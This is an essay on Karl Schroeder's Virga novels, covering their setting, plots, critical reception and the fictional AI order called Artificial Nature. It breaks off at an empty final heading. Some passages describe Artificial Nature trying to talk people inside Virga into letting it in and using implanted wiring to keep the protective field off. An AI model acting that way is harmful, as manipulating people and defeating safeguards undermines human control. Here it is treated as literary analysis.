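# Karl Schroeder's Virga novels and the suppression of advanced AI technology

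## The author, the five novels and the world of Virga

Karl Schroeder's Virga series consists of five science fiction novels published between 2006 and 2012. They take place inside Virga, an artificial world that orbits a distant star. It is a balloon of air thousands of kilometres wide, with almost no gravity. Candesce, the fusion sun at its centre, gives off a suppression field that stops advanced technology from working anywhere inside. The people of Virga therefore fly wooden ships and light their streets with gas, although a technologically advanced people built their world. The field also keeps out Artificial Nature, Schroeder's name for the self-sustaining technological order that surrounds Virga and is trying to get in. The books are adventure stories full of pirates and sword fights, and they also describe a society that escapes artificial intelligence (AI) by living where advanced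 computers cannot run.

### Novelist and foresight consultant

Schroeder was born in Brandon, Manitoba, in 1962. He published his first science fiction story in 1990 and his first solo novel, *Ventus*, in 2000, according to the SF Encyclopedia entry *Schroeder, Karl*. He had already written about AI before Virga. *Ventus* is about a planet that AIs have made habitable with nanotechnology and now govern in their own way.

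Schroeder has a second career in foresight, the study of possible futures for governments and companies. In 2005 the Canadian army had stacks of papers from a series of foresight workshops and wanted them condensed into something a general could absorb. Schroeder turned them into *Crisis in Zefra*, a story about peacekeepers in an invented African city-state about twenty years in the future. In a 2009 interview, io9's *Karl Schroeder Talks About Futurism vs. Science Fiction*, he said that each new technology seemed to imply one outcome on its own, but that the technologies changed one another's effects once he put them together in a story. The smartphone turned out to be the best defence against nearly every new weapon in the scenario, because it let crowds organise themselves. A second army commission, *Crisis in Urlia*, followed in 2011, the year he took a master's degree in foresight,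 according to his biography in MIT Technology Review's *Karl Schroeder*.

Foresight in this sense is a group exercise that produces a set of alternative possibilities rather than a prediction. In Velcro City Tourist Board's *Sense of Wonder*, a 2006 interview, Schroeder contrasted it with futurism, which he called a kind of institutional prophecy run by gurus. He gave the example of the flooding of New Orleans. Some seven years earlier, he said, American disaster planners had written a scenario in which the levees failed during a hurricane, but nobody consulted it when the storm came. By 2009 his ambitions had shifted somewhat, and he told io9 that he hoped to become a forecaster who could make rigorous predictions. But he said that a science fiction writer is never required to be right. Virga is accordingly not a forecast, and Schroeder said in the 2006 interview that his fiction is about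 the present.

### The physical world

The design of Virga begins with an older idea in space engineering, a giant cylinder that spins so that people can live on its inner wall. In *Engineering Virga*, Schroeder calculates that carbon nanotubes would allow such a cylinder to be at least 5,000 kilometres across. If the air turned with it, most of the air would settle in a blanket a few hundred kilometres thick along the wall, and the rest of the interior would be close to a vacuum. A larger cylinder wastes a greater share of its interior, since volume grows faster than surface area. Schroeder instead leaves the shell still and fills all of it with air at sea-level pressure. Anyone who wants weight can then spin a house or a city inside it.

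Sources disagree about how wide Virga is. *Sun of Suns*, a page on Schroeder's website about the first novel, gives 5,000 miles, or about 8,000 kilometres. Gizmodo's review of the fourth book, *Crowdsourcing Leads to Madness In "The Sunless Countries"*, gives about 3,000 miles, and the publisher's description in OverDrive's *Sun of Suns* gives 3,000 kilometres. At the largest of these sizes, Virga would hold roughly nineteen times as much air as at the smallest. Schroeder admitted in the 2006 interview that he had been too careless with his sums to say whether Virga was three or five thousand miles wide.

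The physics seems to allow any of these sizes. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge did some calculations on the dynamics for Schroeder and concluded that Virga would work. Schroeder had kept the diameter below 10,000 kilometres only because he thought readers would not believe in anything bigger. He later found a calculation on the website Crowlspace, according to which a ball of ordinary air starts to collapse under its own gravity only at a diameter of almost 35,000 kilometres.

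Lighting Virga is a harder problem than making it strong enough. Air scatters and absorbs light, so sunlight coming through a window in the shell would redden and fade within a few hundred miles, and a beam strong enough to reach the centre would burn everything near the edge. The interior therefore needs dozens or even hundreds of separate suns, which are fusion reactors that each light a volume of air where crops can grow. The dark, freezing space beyond their reach is called Winter and makes up much of Virga. The politics of the novels follow from this arrangement. In the opening chapters of *Sun of Suns*, the nation of Slipstream has subjugated its neighbour Aerie and can ruin Aerie's harvests by shading one side of the sun they share.

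Schroeder put Candesce at the centre of Virga as a strong source of heat to keep the air moving, much as heat churns the inside of a star. Virga orbits so far from its own star that still air would condense and freeze onto the shell. He has since pointed out that this kind of circulation depends on gravity, which Virga hardly has, and suggests that Candesce might instead drive the winds electrically, by shooting out streams of ions a thousand kilometres long. The suppression field has no role in this engineering, and Schroeder added it for the sake of the story.

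Most people live in wheel-shaped towns that they spin for gravity. They build them of wood and rope because, as Kirkus Reviews (2006) noted, metals are scarce. In Gavin Town, the frontier settlement where the first novel opens, a pair of jet engines must bring the wheel back up to five revolutions a minute once or twice a day, and the inhabitants pay heavy taxes for the gravity. People also ride the same kind of engine, which they call a "bike". It is a metal barrel, open at both ends, with a fan at the front and an alcohol burner in the middle. The rider sits on a saddle, pedals to start the fan and then lights the burner. Travellers follow ropes strung through the air for hundreds of miles, and warships fire broadsides of rockets.

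Schroeder puts the general level of technology at the early twentieth century, except for the suns. The suns' central machinery comes from the principalities around Candesce and uses technologies that, according to Schroeder's first chapter, "no one alive could replicate". The reader therefore learns that this civilisation depends on machines it cannot make before any character mentions a suppression field.

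### The five novels

Schroeder intended the books as linked novels that could be read separately, each centred on a different character. The characters come together only in the last book.

*Sun of Suns* (2006) follows Hayden Griffin, a young man from Aerie, whose mother dies when Slipstream attacks the secret sun she has been building. He takes work as a servant in the household of Slipstream's admiral, Chaison Fanning, intending to kill him. Instead he ends up on Fanning's expedition into Winter, along with the admiral's wife Venera, who runs a private spy network. The ship's armourer, Aubri Mahallan, comes from outside Virga and tells Hayden that Artificial Nature rules there and that Candesce disrupts it. The Fannings are looking for the key to Candesce, which gives its holder access to the field's controls. They want the field off so that their ships can use radar against a stronger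 enemy.

*Queen of Candesce* (2007) follows Venera, who drifts with the key to Spyre, an ancient, slowly disintegrating cylinder that contains dozens of small, jealous states, some only a few acres across. There she poses as the heir of an extinct nation and soon has to deal with a revolution. The reviewer for Fantasy Literature inferred from the book that Candesce's radiation may matter less for holding back technology inside Virga than for keeping out AIs that want to invade. The novel contains little information about these AIs.

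In *Pirate Sun* (2008), Admiral Chaison Fanning is in a foreign prison, where his captors torture him to find out how he switched Candesce off and on. Venera sets out in a refitted tugboat to free him. Antaea Argyre also wants to free him, for her own reasons. She is a scout for the Virga Home Guard, a secretive force that defends Virga against the outside and that many inhabitants think is a myth. Chaison learns more from her about the universe beyond the shell, which Kirkus Reviews described as having evolved into calculating and barely comprehensible computer intelligences. The Guard itself is divided, and Antaea's group within it wants to destroy the field, a split that the Kara.Reviews review of the novel highlights.

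*The Sunless Countries* (2009) moves to the edge of the world, where Leal Maspeth is a history tutor in Sere, a city that has never had a sun. Whole towns are vanishing nearby, and Leal hears an enormous voice in the dark that claims to have a message. She investigates with Hayden Griffin, now famous for building suns. Meanwhile, a party called the Eternists seizes the government. Its members believe that Virga is the entire universe and has always existed, and they settle questions of fact by popular vote and penalize those who abstain. Leal becomes the first human in centuries to learn what Artificial Nature is, and her country exiles her for it.

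*Ashes of Candesce* (2012) opens with Antaea, whom the Guard has expelled, searching Sere for Leal. In the prologue, which the publisher released as Schroeder's *Ashes of Candesce (Excerpt)* (2012), the local government shows foreign reporters a giant hibernating animal and blames it for the disappearances, and the Home Guard goes along with the story. Leal is by then outside Virga, in a neighbouring bubble called Aethyr. There she meets Keir Chen, a boy who seems to be growing younger and whose forgotten past matters to the whole conflict. He belongs to Renaissance, one of the few groups beyond Virga that still resist Artificial Nature. Leal and Keir return with her message and join Antaea and the Fannings in trying to unite Virga's quarrelling nations. Some of the opposition comes from within Virga, including from the aristocrat Inshiri Ferance, who expects a bargain with Artificial Nature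 to make her ruler of the world.

### Old stories in a strange place

The plots are deliberately familiar. Schroeder told io9 that he had modelled each of the first four books on a well-known story:

- *Sun of Suns* on *Master and Commander*, Patrick O'Brian's novel of naval war
- *Queen of Candesce* on *The Count of Monte Cristo*
- *Pirate Sun* on the *Odyssey*
- *The Sunless Countries* on *Bridget Jones*

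He explained the choice by what he calls the principle of constants and variables. A science fiction writer may change the setting, the technology, the characters or the plot, but changing them all at once leaves readers with nothing familiar. Because Virga is already disorienting, he filled it with recognisable adventurers and a society close to steampunk's, the branch of science fiction that imagines advanced machines in a nineteenth-century style.

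He said in the same interview that the series contains no science discovered after 1940, to show how much the genre could still do with old physics. This is true of what the characters deal with every day, such as momentum, air resistance and spin. It is hard to reconcile with the nanotubes and modern fusion reactor designs in his own engineering notes, and harder still with Artificial Nature.

### How the premise arose

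Schroeder began the Virga novels with their setting, not with an argument about AI. Around 1990 he wrote an unpublished novel that took place in a huge glass sphere with asteroids floating inside, and he later combined the idea with jet engines that people ride on saddles. He credits Larry Niven's Smoke Ring and Iain Banks's *Look to Windward* as precedents for a weightless world full of air, and says that his own contribution was to follow the consequences further. *Lady of Mazes* (2005), a dense novel about what technology is, had exhausted him, and he wanted to write something purely for fun. In *My Science Fiction*, he divides his novels into those in which every element serves a central message and those that sprawl and can hold any sort of story, and he counts the Virga books among the second kind.

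Schroeder designed Virga as a setting for sword fights, but he then had to explain why a low-technology civilisation lived inside an object that only a very high technology could have made. He told Velcro City Tourist Board in 2006 that the real answer might be "because I wanted it to", but he did not find that satisfying. While looking for a better justification he invented Artificial Nature, which he said was already threatening to steal the show. The series' treatment of AI thus started as a fix for a plot problem, though he also said in the same interview that advancing technology always puts social systems under strain, that this had been the theme of *Lady of Mazes*, and that he was not about to ignore it in Virga.

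Arthur Bangs, in SFFWorld's *Queen of Candesce by Karl Schroeder* (2007), enjoyed the intrigue on Spyre but finished the book no wiser about what Artificial Nature was or wanted, and wondered when Schroeder would get to the real story. Five years later, in *Rich Horton Reviews Ashes of Candesce*, the critic Rich Horton judged that the series is mainly about the nature of artificial intelligence, how humans can live with it, and the danger of a life too far removed from real bodies. He sees the central conflict as one between Artificial Nature, which he describes as essentially virtual existence, and intelligences that have bodies and are constrained by the physical world. He adds that Schroeder's own conception is more complex.

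## Artificial Nature, the force outside Virga

Artificial Nature grew out of technology that people built for their own purposes. Schroeder's explanation of how it escaped their control depends on a condition he calls the technological maximum. In a 2012 interview with Singularity Weblog, he said a civilisation reaches this maximum when it has systems that can rapidly perform natural selection on technological designs.

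### The technological maximum

Natural selection needs variation, a test, and copying of whatever passes the test. A computer with an accurate model of physics can supply all three by generating variants of a machine, simulating how each would perform, and starting again from the best. Schroeder illustrated the result with a speech from *The Sunless Countries*, in which a character assumes that everyone has the same perfect model of physics and fast enough computers. Anyone can then obtain any machine, without understanding it, by selecting for what it does until the design "eventually pops out". Nobody can keep an advantage for long, since a rival can evolve the same device. The character concludes that technology is at a stalemate everywhere in the universe, which Schroeder compared to the biological stalemate on Earth before human beings evolved.

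This leaves people only the job of deciding what to select for. If machines also take over that job and can build the results, technology no longer needs human direction. Designs that spread well will then persist whether or not they are useful to anyone.

The speech's argument depends heavily on the words "fast enough", because even a perfect model of physics does not guarantee that a search will find every possible machine in a reasonable time. Even if both sides have equally good designs, one may be more powerful because it has far more matter and energy with which to build. Within the novels, though, the premise explains why a society outside Virga could not protect itself simply by inventing better technology.

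### What it wants from people

The first chapter of the last novel, available as a sample in BingeBooks' *Ashes of Candesce*, opens with a chase. Leal and about a dozen other people are climbing the wall of Aethyr towards the only door back to Virga, and something has been following them for days. It calls Leal by name and asks her to wait so that it can help her. When she slips and hangs by her fingertips over a drop, she is sure that it would neither kill her nor leave her there. She dreads being rescued by it so much that she wonders whether to let go. It finally catches up at the mouth of a tunnel, in the shape of a man, and says that it just wants to talk. One of her companions shoots it, and an avalanche sweeps it away. When Keir, who has only just met the group, asks why they shot the man, Leal tells him that it was not a man.

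Leal's fear is connected to a companion who set out with her and is now gone. She tells herself that he will not be back, despite what the distant voice promises. Antaea has lost someone too, her sister Telen. In the prologue, Schroeder writes that Telen found out what lay beyond Virga's walls and was "more than killed for that knowledge".

A joke in the first novel may help explain what could be worse than death. Christian Sauvé, in *Sun of Suns (The Virga series), Karl Schroeder*, enjoyed a passing reference to a "Chinese Room Personality". The phrase alludes to John Searle's thought experiment, in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for handling the symbols. A personality of this kind could keep up a conversation without understanding it. If Leal's pursuer is similar, it could bring back her friend's voice and manner with no person behind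 them.

The publisher's summary describes Artificial Nature as making a final bid to destroy Virga. According to Metaphorosis' *Ashes of Candesce* (2024), a reader review, Artificial Nature aims to shut down Virga's protections and bring the inhabitants into its own culture. These accounts are compatible, since Virga could cease to exist as a separate society while everyone in it survived in some form. A synopsis of *Ashes of Candesce* adds that Artificial Nature, having failed to force its way in, now looks for allies inside and tries to persuade people to let it in. An offer of help from Artificial Nature is therefore not evidence of good intentions.

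Reviewers disagree about what is making the offer. Horton sets virtual existence against intelligences with bodies. The Metaphorosis review instead describes a culture focused on consciousness, and says that a living but non-conscious culture offers Virga an alliance against it.

The opening chapter gives some support to each view. The pursuer heaves itself over rocks and staggers when a bullet hits it, so Artificial Nature is not confined to virtual worlds. Its human enemies also make heavy use of virtual layers. Metaphorosis's reading would explain why something that threatens people is so eager to talk to them, but it is hard to reconcile with Schroeder's 2006 statement that the future lay in unconscious processes. Horton's emphasis on bodies seems to better explain what divides the two sides. Whether a mind can be an ally depends on its having particular needs, not on its being conscious,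 and even a friendly mind is dangerous without them.

### Life outside Virga

Leal already has an ally, the emissary of an alien civilisation for which she has become the spokeswoman. The emissary has more than one body. During the climb, one of them, a large four-footed creature, unravels part of itself into a rope, which coils around her hand and hauls her up the cliff. Another is a doll that sits on her shoulder and talks into her ear. It has a coil of wire for one arm, broken pencils for the other, a porcelain knob for a head, screws for eyes and the reed from a ship's horn for a mouth. Fine threads of nanotechnology hold the junk together and move it. Leal talks to the doll because she can cup it in her hands and, for moments at a time, treat it as a being like herself.

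Keir recognises the creatures with her as morphonts, artificial life-forms that build their own bodies from strands of nanotechnology. They walk on the downhill side of the climbers with their trunks and tails entwined, forming a sort of living guardrail, and one carries a man into the tunnel on its back. Keir's scry, the processors and interfaces through which he communicates, connects with theirs at once but gets no reply from the humans, who carry nothing it could connect to. Keir considers morphonts a sign of the arena, a region of rich and free worlds that he also considers very dangerous.

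The oaks control the lower country of Aethyr, which they have filled with forests and grasslands where strange predators hunt. Sometimes the oaks themselves prowl. Sauvé mentions that flowers and trees in the book have their own AI agents, which suggests how an oak could deal with other powers, using AI to pursue its interests. Even the city where Keir lives is an artificial being, a "metropoloid" that calls itself Brink and has built itself strong enough to withstand falling glaciers.

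Brink is dark and almost empty. Keir's group, the Renaissance, occupies one tower, Complication Hall, where its adults raise and teach a few children. Its members resist Artificial Nature without giving up advanced machines. Keir sees in the dark through a cloud of mechanical dragonflies, and he has secretly grown an ornithopter, an aircraft with flapping wings, by feeding it metals and silicates. But he does not feel safe and plans to run away. He regrets not trying a different door, which leads to the one world he knows would be safe for his kind.

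In *Ashes of Candesce*, Switzer (2024) wrote that the book is about working out which beings are on your side. Appearance is little help, since the pursuer looks human and speaks politely, while the emissary is a talking heap of junk. Leal trusts the emissary because it has saved her life more than once.

### Bodies and purposes

People outside Virga can change their bodies as they like. When Keir first sees Leal, he finds her features oddly arranged, as though she had never bothered to adjust her bone structure or skin. Nobody has ever offered to pay him for anything, and he has to ask what people pay with, while in Virga a town must pay even for its gravity.

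This freedom carries a risk. An animal's body imposes needs such as food and warmth, which give it reasons to prefer one thing to another. A sufficiently advanced mind could satisfy all such needs at once, then redesign itself so that it no longer had them. It could alter its other wants in the same way. To decide which wants to keep, it would have to use some further want, but it could change that one too. Eventually it would have no fixed basis for choosing, and its purposes could drift or disappear.

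A good objection to this is that a mind able to change its wants need not do so, and its existing wants give it a reason to refuse. A parent would turn down a pill that ended their love for their children, because the children would suffer. But the mind would have to keep refusing, and over centuries, small changes that each seemed harmless could add up to the loss of its original purpose. The argument is therefore more convincing about the long run than about any single decision, and Artificial Nature has had a long time to develop.

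Bodies may matter for thinking as well as for wanting. In the Singularity Weblog interview, Schroeder used the example of catching a fly ball in baseball. The player gets to the right place by running backwards while covering the ball with his glove and keeping his arm at a constant angle to the horizon, not by calculating the ball's path. His body and surroundings spare him some of the calculation that a disembodied mind would have to do.

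Keir himself is shrinking and losing track of his purposes. He has been marking his height on a wall, and the latest mark is at least half a centimetre below the previous one. He also knows less than he used to and can no longer remember why he began some of his projects.

In a passage that Switzer quotes, a character in the novel defines velleity as a vague desire without enough will to act on it, and calls it "our true enemy". The speaker is talking about politics and expects the nations of Virga to hear Leal's warning with mild interest and then do nothing. The remark would also apply to a mind whose every desire is optional.

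### The mighty Brick

About a week earlier, Keir made a small AI believe that it was a brick, then forgot about it. It is now lying in the corner of an empty room, beside a half-open bag of food that he needs for his ornithopter. As he reaches for the bag, points of light rise into the air and a tiny voice in his head announces, "I am the mighty Brick! Tremble before me, mortal!" The lights are miniature aircraft, which dive at his hand. His dragonflies fight them off with equally small machine guns while he grabs the bag, and he runs from the room before the brick can aim its howitzers.

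This comic scene separates an AI's abilities from its goals. The AI can speak, build aircraft and organise a defence, but these abilities don't determine what it will defend. Keir determined that when he told it what it was. If he had told it that it was something else, it would presumably have defended that thing just as fiercely. On this view, an AI's goals depend on what it takes itself to be, so whoever gives it an identity has much control over what it will fight for.

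The AI's goals cannot come only from its identity, though. A brick needs nothing, so it has no reason to object when someone takes a bag from beside it. The AI's urge to defend itself and its supplies must come from somewhere else, perhaps its original design. Keir's ornithopter has needs but shows no sign of a self to protect. It asks for food in a "mindless monotone", and when he punches its wing it merely shuffles aside.

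Keir remembers only that he meant the brick as some kind of reminder to himself. It may have been meant to remind him that a mind needs to be something in particular before it can want anything. That would fit the argument about embodiment and explain the oaks, whose AIs take on the interests of a tree. Schroeder returned to the idea in later work. In an episode of the podcast *The Science in The Fiction*, he discussed AIs that think they are eagles or forests and act on behalf of beings that have had no economic or political representation.

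### Thinkers and reproducers

Keir gave the brick its identity deliberately. If nobody gives a machine an identity, selection will still favour some kinds of behaviour over others. Schroeder told Velcro City Tourist Board in 2006 that natural selection seems more capable of originality than sentient thought. He suspected that human creativity is itself a process of selection beneath consciousness. He therefore expected a future of "efficient reproducers, not efficient thinkers", rather than one of ever-increasing intelligence.

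Schroeder was arguing against the technological singularity, the idea that machine intelligence will bring change so rapid that no one can predict what life will be like afterwards. His particular target was the inventor Ray Kurzweil's vision of sentient machines. Artificial Nature is his alternative. It has enormous technological power but needs no supreme intellect in charge, because selection can produce the machines and determine which of them spread.

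Schroeder's own comparison with life on Earth exposes a weak point in the argument. By his account, the biological stalemate lasted until human beings evolved. They differed from other species largely in their ability to think, so thinking can evidently be a very efficient way to reproduce. He could reply that the technological maximum rules out another such break in the stalemate, since everyone can already evolve every possible machine. But that reply depends on the perfect model of physics, which exists only in the novels.

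Schroeder also denied in 2006 that change was accelerating. He said the greatest change in history came about a century earlier, when his great-grandparents went from an almost medieval way of life to electricity, radio, air travel, running water and modern medicine within about twenty years. He saw nothing comparable happening and did not expect genetic engineering or nanotechnology to change that. The progress of AI since then has made this view much harder to defend. By 2012 his tone was milder, and he treated the singularity as possible but improbable, calling it an old idea that was still usable as one lens among others.

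In between, Schroeder (2011) looked to astronomy for evidence in *The Deepening Paradox*, which discusses a paper by Keith Wiley on why humans see no sign of alien civilisations. Wiley calculated that, even on cautious assumptions, hundreds to billions of self-copying alien probes should already be in the solar system. Schroeder's preferred explanation was that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from nature. Waste heat and stray signals would reveal a civilisation, but a very efficient one would produce neither. He pointed out that astronomers had found none of the vast computers that some people predict will be built from the resources of entire star systems.

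However, an empty universe would look the same. Schroeder acknowledged that nobody had searched comprehensively for such structures, and that his case required life to be common. The future he had in mind, which he calls the Rewilding, was also more welcoming than the one in the novels. In it, people keep their own ambitions and form partnerships with natural systems, for instance by letting wetlands purify their water. Artificial Nature also erases the line between technology and nature, but human ambitions no longer direct it.

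### Explained or portrayed

Andrew Plotkin, in a review of *Ashes of Candesce*, agreed that the series more or less answers the question of what Artificial Nature means, but complained that Schroeder tells readers the answer without showing it. He liked the aggressive oaks and the "killer tulip planters", but did not think they portrayed an ecosystem that has moved beyond humanity and consciousness. He thought the great novel on this subject had yet to appear, unless it was Peter Watts's *Blindsight*, in which humans meet aliens that are highly intelligent but not conscious. Chad Orzel, in *Karl Schroeder, The Sunless Countries*, enjoyed the fourth book but was likewise "not sold" on Artificial Nature, though he did not say why.

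Other reviewers were more satisfied. Russ Allbery, who also saw a connection with *Blindsight*, found *The Sunless Countries* the most intellectually interesting of the first four books. Horton found the description and argument in the last book fascinating. *Ashes of Candesce* (Schroeder, 2013), a page on the author's website, collects further praise. Russell Letson of *Locus* admired how the plot's secrets connect with the play of ideas, and Tom Sandborn of *The Globe and Mail*, who had not read the earlier volumes, found remarkably sophisticated reflections on embodiment, attachment and AI. Sauvé, a friend of Schroeder's, thought him most compelling when speculating and weaker when writing action.

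Most of this praise is for the ideas, so it does not really answer Plotkin, who accepted that the books explain themselves. The opening chapter is a better reply. Leal's terror of being rescued conveys the threat before anyone explains it, and the brick turns a theory about goals into a fight over a bag of supplies. But both scenes show a single artificial being dealing with a human. Neither gives much sense of how countless such beings live with one another when no human is present, which is what Plotkin found missing. Schroeder made this hard to show by telling the story mostly through people from Virga, the one place where Artificial Nature cannot function.

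## How Candesce's field works, who controls it and how it is attacked

Candesce protects Virga by disabling the kinds of machines that Artificial Nature depends on. Its suppression field stops nanotechnology and electronics, including computers and radar, but engines, guns, gaslight and the fusion suns still work. The people of Virga live within these limits, but none of them could build or explain the field.

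### What still works

The first three chapters of *Sun of Suns*, which Schroeder offers in *Downloads*, are full of working machinery. Gas lights the night market in Gavin Town, the town's defenders have rifles, and the attacking cruisers fire rockets. Cable cars run between the spinning towns of Rush, the capital of Slipstream.

People in Virga also have cameras, and one scene shows how they manage without anything more advanced. A spy brings Venera two photographs of an enemy dockyard with a huge grey shape in the background. Hayden, then her servant, glimpses them and works out the shape's size. Between the two pictures, a bike near the camera has moved about 600 feet. Bikes of the same model are flying alongside the grey shape, so they must have moved about 600 feet too. That distance is a little less than half the shape's length, so it is a ship somewhat over 1,200 feet long. This method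 depends on clear air and on a spy getting close enough to take the pictures.

Candesce's field leaves Virga with more than enough electric power but no electronics, which use small currents to carry and process signals. Hayden starts a bike's engine with a solenoid, a coil that becomes a magnet when current flows through it. Schroeder's *Engineering Virga* describes the suns as reactors that fuse boron and produce almost pure electricity. Much of this energy leaves as light and heat, but gigawatts of electricity remain, and a world without ground has nowhere to discharge them. Large voltage differences therefore build up across the air, and Hayden trails a wire behind his bike to shed the charge. A calculating machine made of gears would presumably run in Virga too, but far too slowly to evolve new technology in simulation.

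The field seems to end at or near Virga's wall. Aethyr is attached to Virga, and a door connects them, yet in the first chapter of *Ashes of Candesce* Aethyr is full of machines that could not run in Virga. Nanotechnology moves the emissary's doll, and Keir's processors calculate almost instantly when a falling glacier will hit the climbers. Keir knows Virga from pictures as a place where "only the most primitive of technologies worked".

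Candesce's field stops machines that enter Virga from outside, but it does not necessarily destroy them. Aubri Mahallan, the armourer on Fanning's expedition, has lived in Virga with Artificial Nature's wiring inside her, and when the field shuts down, the wiring can still control her. Any invading technology already inside Virga may therefore start working again when the field shuts down.

### The physics of the field

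It is hard to see how a field could disable nanotechnology and electronics but leave people alive. Nerves work by electrical signals, and living cells are full of molecular machines that copy, cut and assemble other molecules. The field would have to disable an artificial device without harming a protein of about the same size. Known ways of attacking electronics are much less selective. Radio noise can jam radar and a strong electromagnetic pulse can burn out a circuit, but neither singles out nanotechnology.

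Schroeder saves his explanation of the field for *Ashes of Candesce*, where it involves the mathematics of quantum gravity. A theory of quantum gravity would reconcile quantum mechanics, the physics of the smallest scales, with Einstein's account of gravity. Plotkin did not believe the explanation at all and called it a "macguffin", a device that the plot needs but whose details matter little. He conceded that it appears in only one scene. But the whole setting depends on it, and for him its weakness undermined the series. Tom, a reader on Goodreads, was also disappointed that the answer to one of the series' big mysteries was "basically a bunch of technobabble".

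The explanation also fits poorly with the rule Schroeder described to io9 in 2009, that the series contains no science discovered after 1940. Radar passes, since several countries had it by then. Quantum gravity perhaps passes on a technicality, because physicists had begun to work on it in the 1930s, but they had no theory from which anyone could design a machine, let alone one that suppresses technology across thousands of kilometres. Schroeder was still writing the last book when he gave the interview, so he may have stated the rule before he had the explanation.

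Schroeder also gives a looser rule in his engineering notes, that he avoids impossible technologies unless he absolutely has to invent one, because working within known science leads to more interesting solutions. The field looks like his exception. Plotkin's complaint is fair as a judgment of the science, but it matters less for the plots, which only require that someone can switch the field off and that its enemies do not understand it.

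The second requirement is also a problem because, according to Tom, the earlier books establish that Artificial Nature cannot make genuinely new scientific discoveries. Most of its factions hate Virga, he writes, because it is the one part of their universe that makes no sense to them. This limit on discovery fits the way Artificial Nature invents things, since it breeds designs inside a simulation and can find only what its model of physics allows. If the field depends on physics that the model leaves out, a machine could pass every simulated test and still fail as soon as it entered Virga, and more computing power would not help.

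The speech about the technological stalemate in *The Sunless Countries* depends on everyone having a perfect model of physics. With such a model, Artificial Nature could have worked out the field long ago. Either the speaker is wrong about the model, or the field is a mystery only because the story needs one. The first reading is better for the series because it makes Virga the place where a civilisation that believes it has finished science can discover that it has not.

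### The key and the Home Guard

At the start of the series, nobody has the key to Candesce. It is part of a fabled treasure, and the map to the treasure is inside an artefact in a station on Virga's skin. The treasure lies in a sargasso, a region where toxic gases have built up and people need special equipment to breathe. The key is fairly safe as long as people think the treasure is a legend, but Virga has no other defence if someone finds the key.

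The Virga Home Guard does not have the key, though it might seem the natural custodian. Antaea, one of the Guard's own scouts, has to go looking for it. Guard members are among the few inhabitants who know of a larger world beyond the wall, as Mervi Hamalainen (2009) notes in a review of *Pirate Sun* for Curled Up With a Good Book. The Guard is also powerful. In the prologue to *Ashes of Candesce*, dozens of its cruisers are patrolling the sunless countries, a local government is anxious for its approval, and people who impersonate its officers usually disappear.

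Virga depends on a machine that nobody inside it knows how to replace. Many of its inhabitants are used to this on a smaller scale, since the nations that live by a sun rely on central machinery that nobody can make any more. But a nation that loses its sun can ask its neighbours for light, whereas if Candesce's field fails for good, every nation loses its protection at once.

Vernor Vinge, who checked the dynamics of Virga for Schroeder, had used a similar limit in his own fiction. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) and its companion novels, the galaxy is divided into regions called the Zones of Thought. In the outer regions, ships can travel faster than light and machines can become far more intelligent than people. Neither is possible further in, where Earth lies, and near the core even human intelligence fails. Vinge told Blaschke, in *Vernor Vinge* (2003), that the zones gave him a "very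 tunable restriction on progress". He expected superhuman minds to make the real future unintelligible, so a writer who wanted human-sized characters had to keep such minds out of the story. Schroeder's field serves the same purpose. Vinge's limits depend on location, so a character who wants better technology can travel outwards to get it, whereas Schroeder's limit comes from a single machine that can be switched off, which gives his characters a reason to fight for control of it.

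### A night without the field

The first people to switch the field off are trying to save their country, Slipstream. Venera's spies have found that a rival nation, Falcon Formation, is building a giant dreadnought and a fleet of heavy cruisers in a hidden dockyard, each cruiser with a crew of at least three hundred. Venera concludes that Slipstream's border dispute with another neighbour, Mavery, is meant to draw the navy away from the capital. Slipstream's ruler, the Pilot, orders Admiral Chaison Fanning to move against Mavery anyway, but Fanning takes part of Slipstream's fleet to look for the key to Candesce.

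Fanning plans to turn off the field for a short time, use radar to find and destroy the Falcon ships, and then turn the field back on. Battles in Virga take place among clouds and in darkness, so a captain who can see through both has an enormous advantage. Since radar has never worked there, the enemy has no reason to own any.

The plan depends on Mahallan, who builds the radar sets and can work the controls inside Candesce. During the voyage, she tells Hayden that she is in exile in Virga for trying to overthrow Artificial Nature, and the two become lovers. Once they have the key, she, Hayden and Venera enter Candesce while the sun is dark, and Mahallan disables the field. Fanning's ships hit the Falcon fleet hard, although he eventually has to ram the dreadnought with his own ship.

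The wiring in Mahallan's body then forces her to leave the field off, and Artificial Nature begins to enter Virga. Venera kills her and restores the field. Hayden and Venera escape on his bike as Candesce is about to light again. Artificial Nature comes closer to taking Virga that night than at any earlier point in the story.

The episode shows that commanders would be tempted to shut down the field even if everyone involved were decent and well informed. Slipstream gets all the benefit of the shutdown, but every nation in Virga is put in danger, and Fanning consults none of them. He also succeeds by his own standards. Publishers Weekly describes the operation as a daring raid that foiled an attack on his home. A commander in his position would struggle to let his country lose a war to avoid a threat that most people have never heard of.

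Mahallan poses a separate danger. The Fannings need an outsider because nobody in Virga understands the machinery, so they cannot check her work or know what else she has brought with her. She may have hated Artificial Nature as much as she said, but she was not free to act on it, so screening people for their beliefs would not have identified her as a threat.

### The hunt for the key

Switching the field off also shows everyone that it can be done. In *Queen of Candesce*, Venera still has the key when she arrives on Spyre, where a nation called Sacrus wants it. In a Goodreads review, Peter Bradley describes Sacrus as confined to a small territory on Spyre but with influence that seems to reach throughout Virga. The key would let Sacrus expand. According to a Publishers Weekly review quoted on Schroeder's website, Venera realises that the key could unlock a long-lost technology and also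 destroy entire worlds.

This time the weakness is that the key can be stolen. Sacrus doesn't need to defeat the Home Guard or understand Candesce if it can take the key from Venera. Virga's safety therefore depends for the whole novel on one grieving and very determined woman, who is not an ideal guardian. She believes that her husband is dead, and according to the publisher's summary her need for revenge is even more pressing to her than the key. The only other possession she cares about is the bullet that once shattered her jaw, which she carries because she hopes to find out who fired it.

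Venera's husband is in fact alive, and Falcon Formation is holding him in a weightless prison. In *Pirate Sun*, according to Kirkus Reviews, he refuses under torture to reveal that she has the key. Someone who wants to control the field can therefore target anyone who knows where the key is, as well as the key itself.

Antaea's motive is harder to guard against than greed. Someone is holding her sister Telen hostage, and she needs the key to get her back. So she helps Fanning escape, though he nearly ruins her plan by insisting on rescuing his men as well. In the end she fails to save Telen. Antaea belongs to the organisation that is supposed to protect Virga from the outside and knows far more about the danger than Fanning did, but blackmail still gives her a reason to put the key at risk.

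Fanning had treated the field as an obstacle to remove for an evening. Kirkus adds that he comes to realise Artificial Nature may be closer, and a much greater threat, than everybody assumes.

### Talking the gates open

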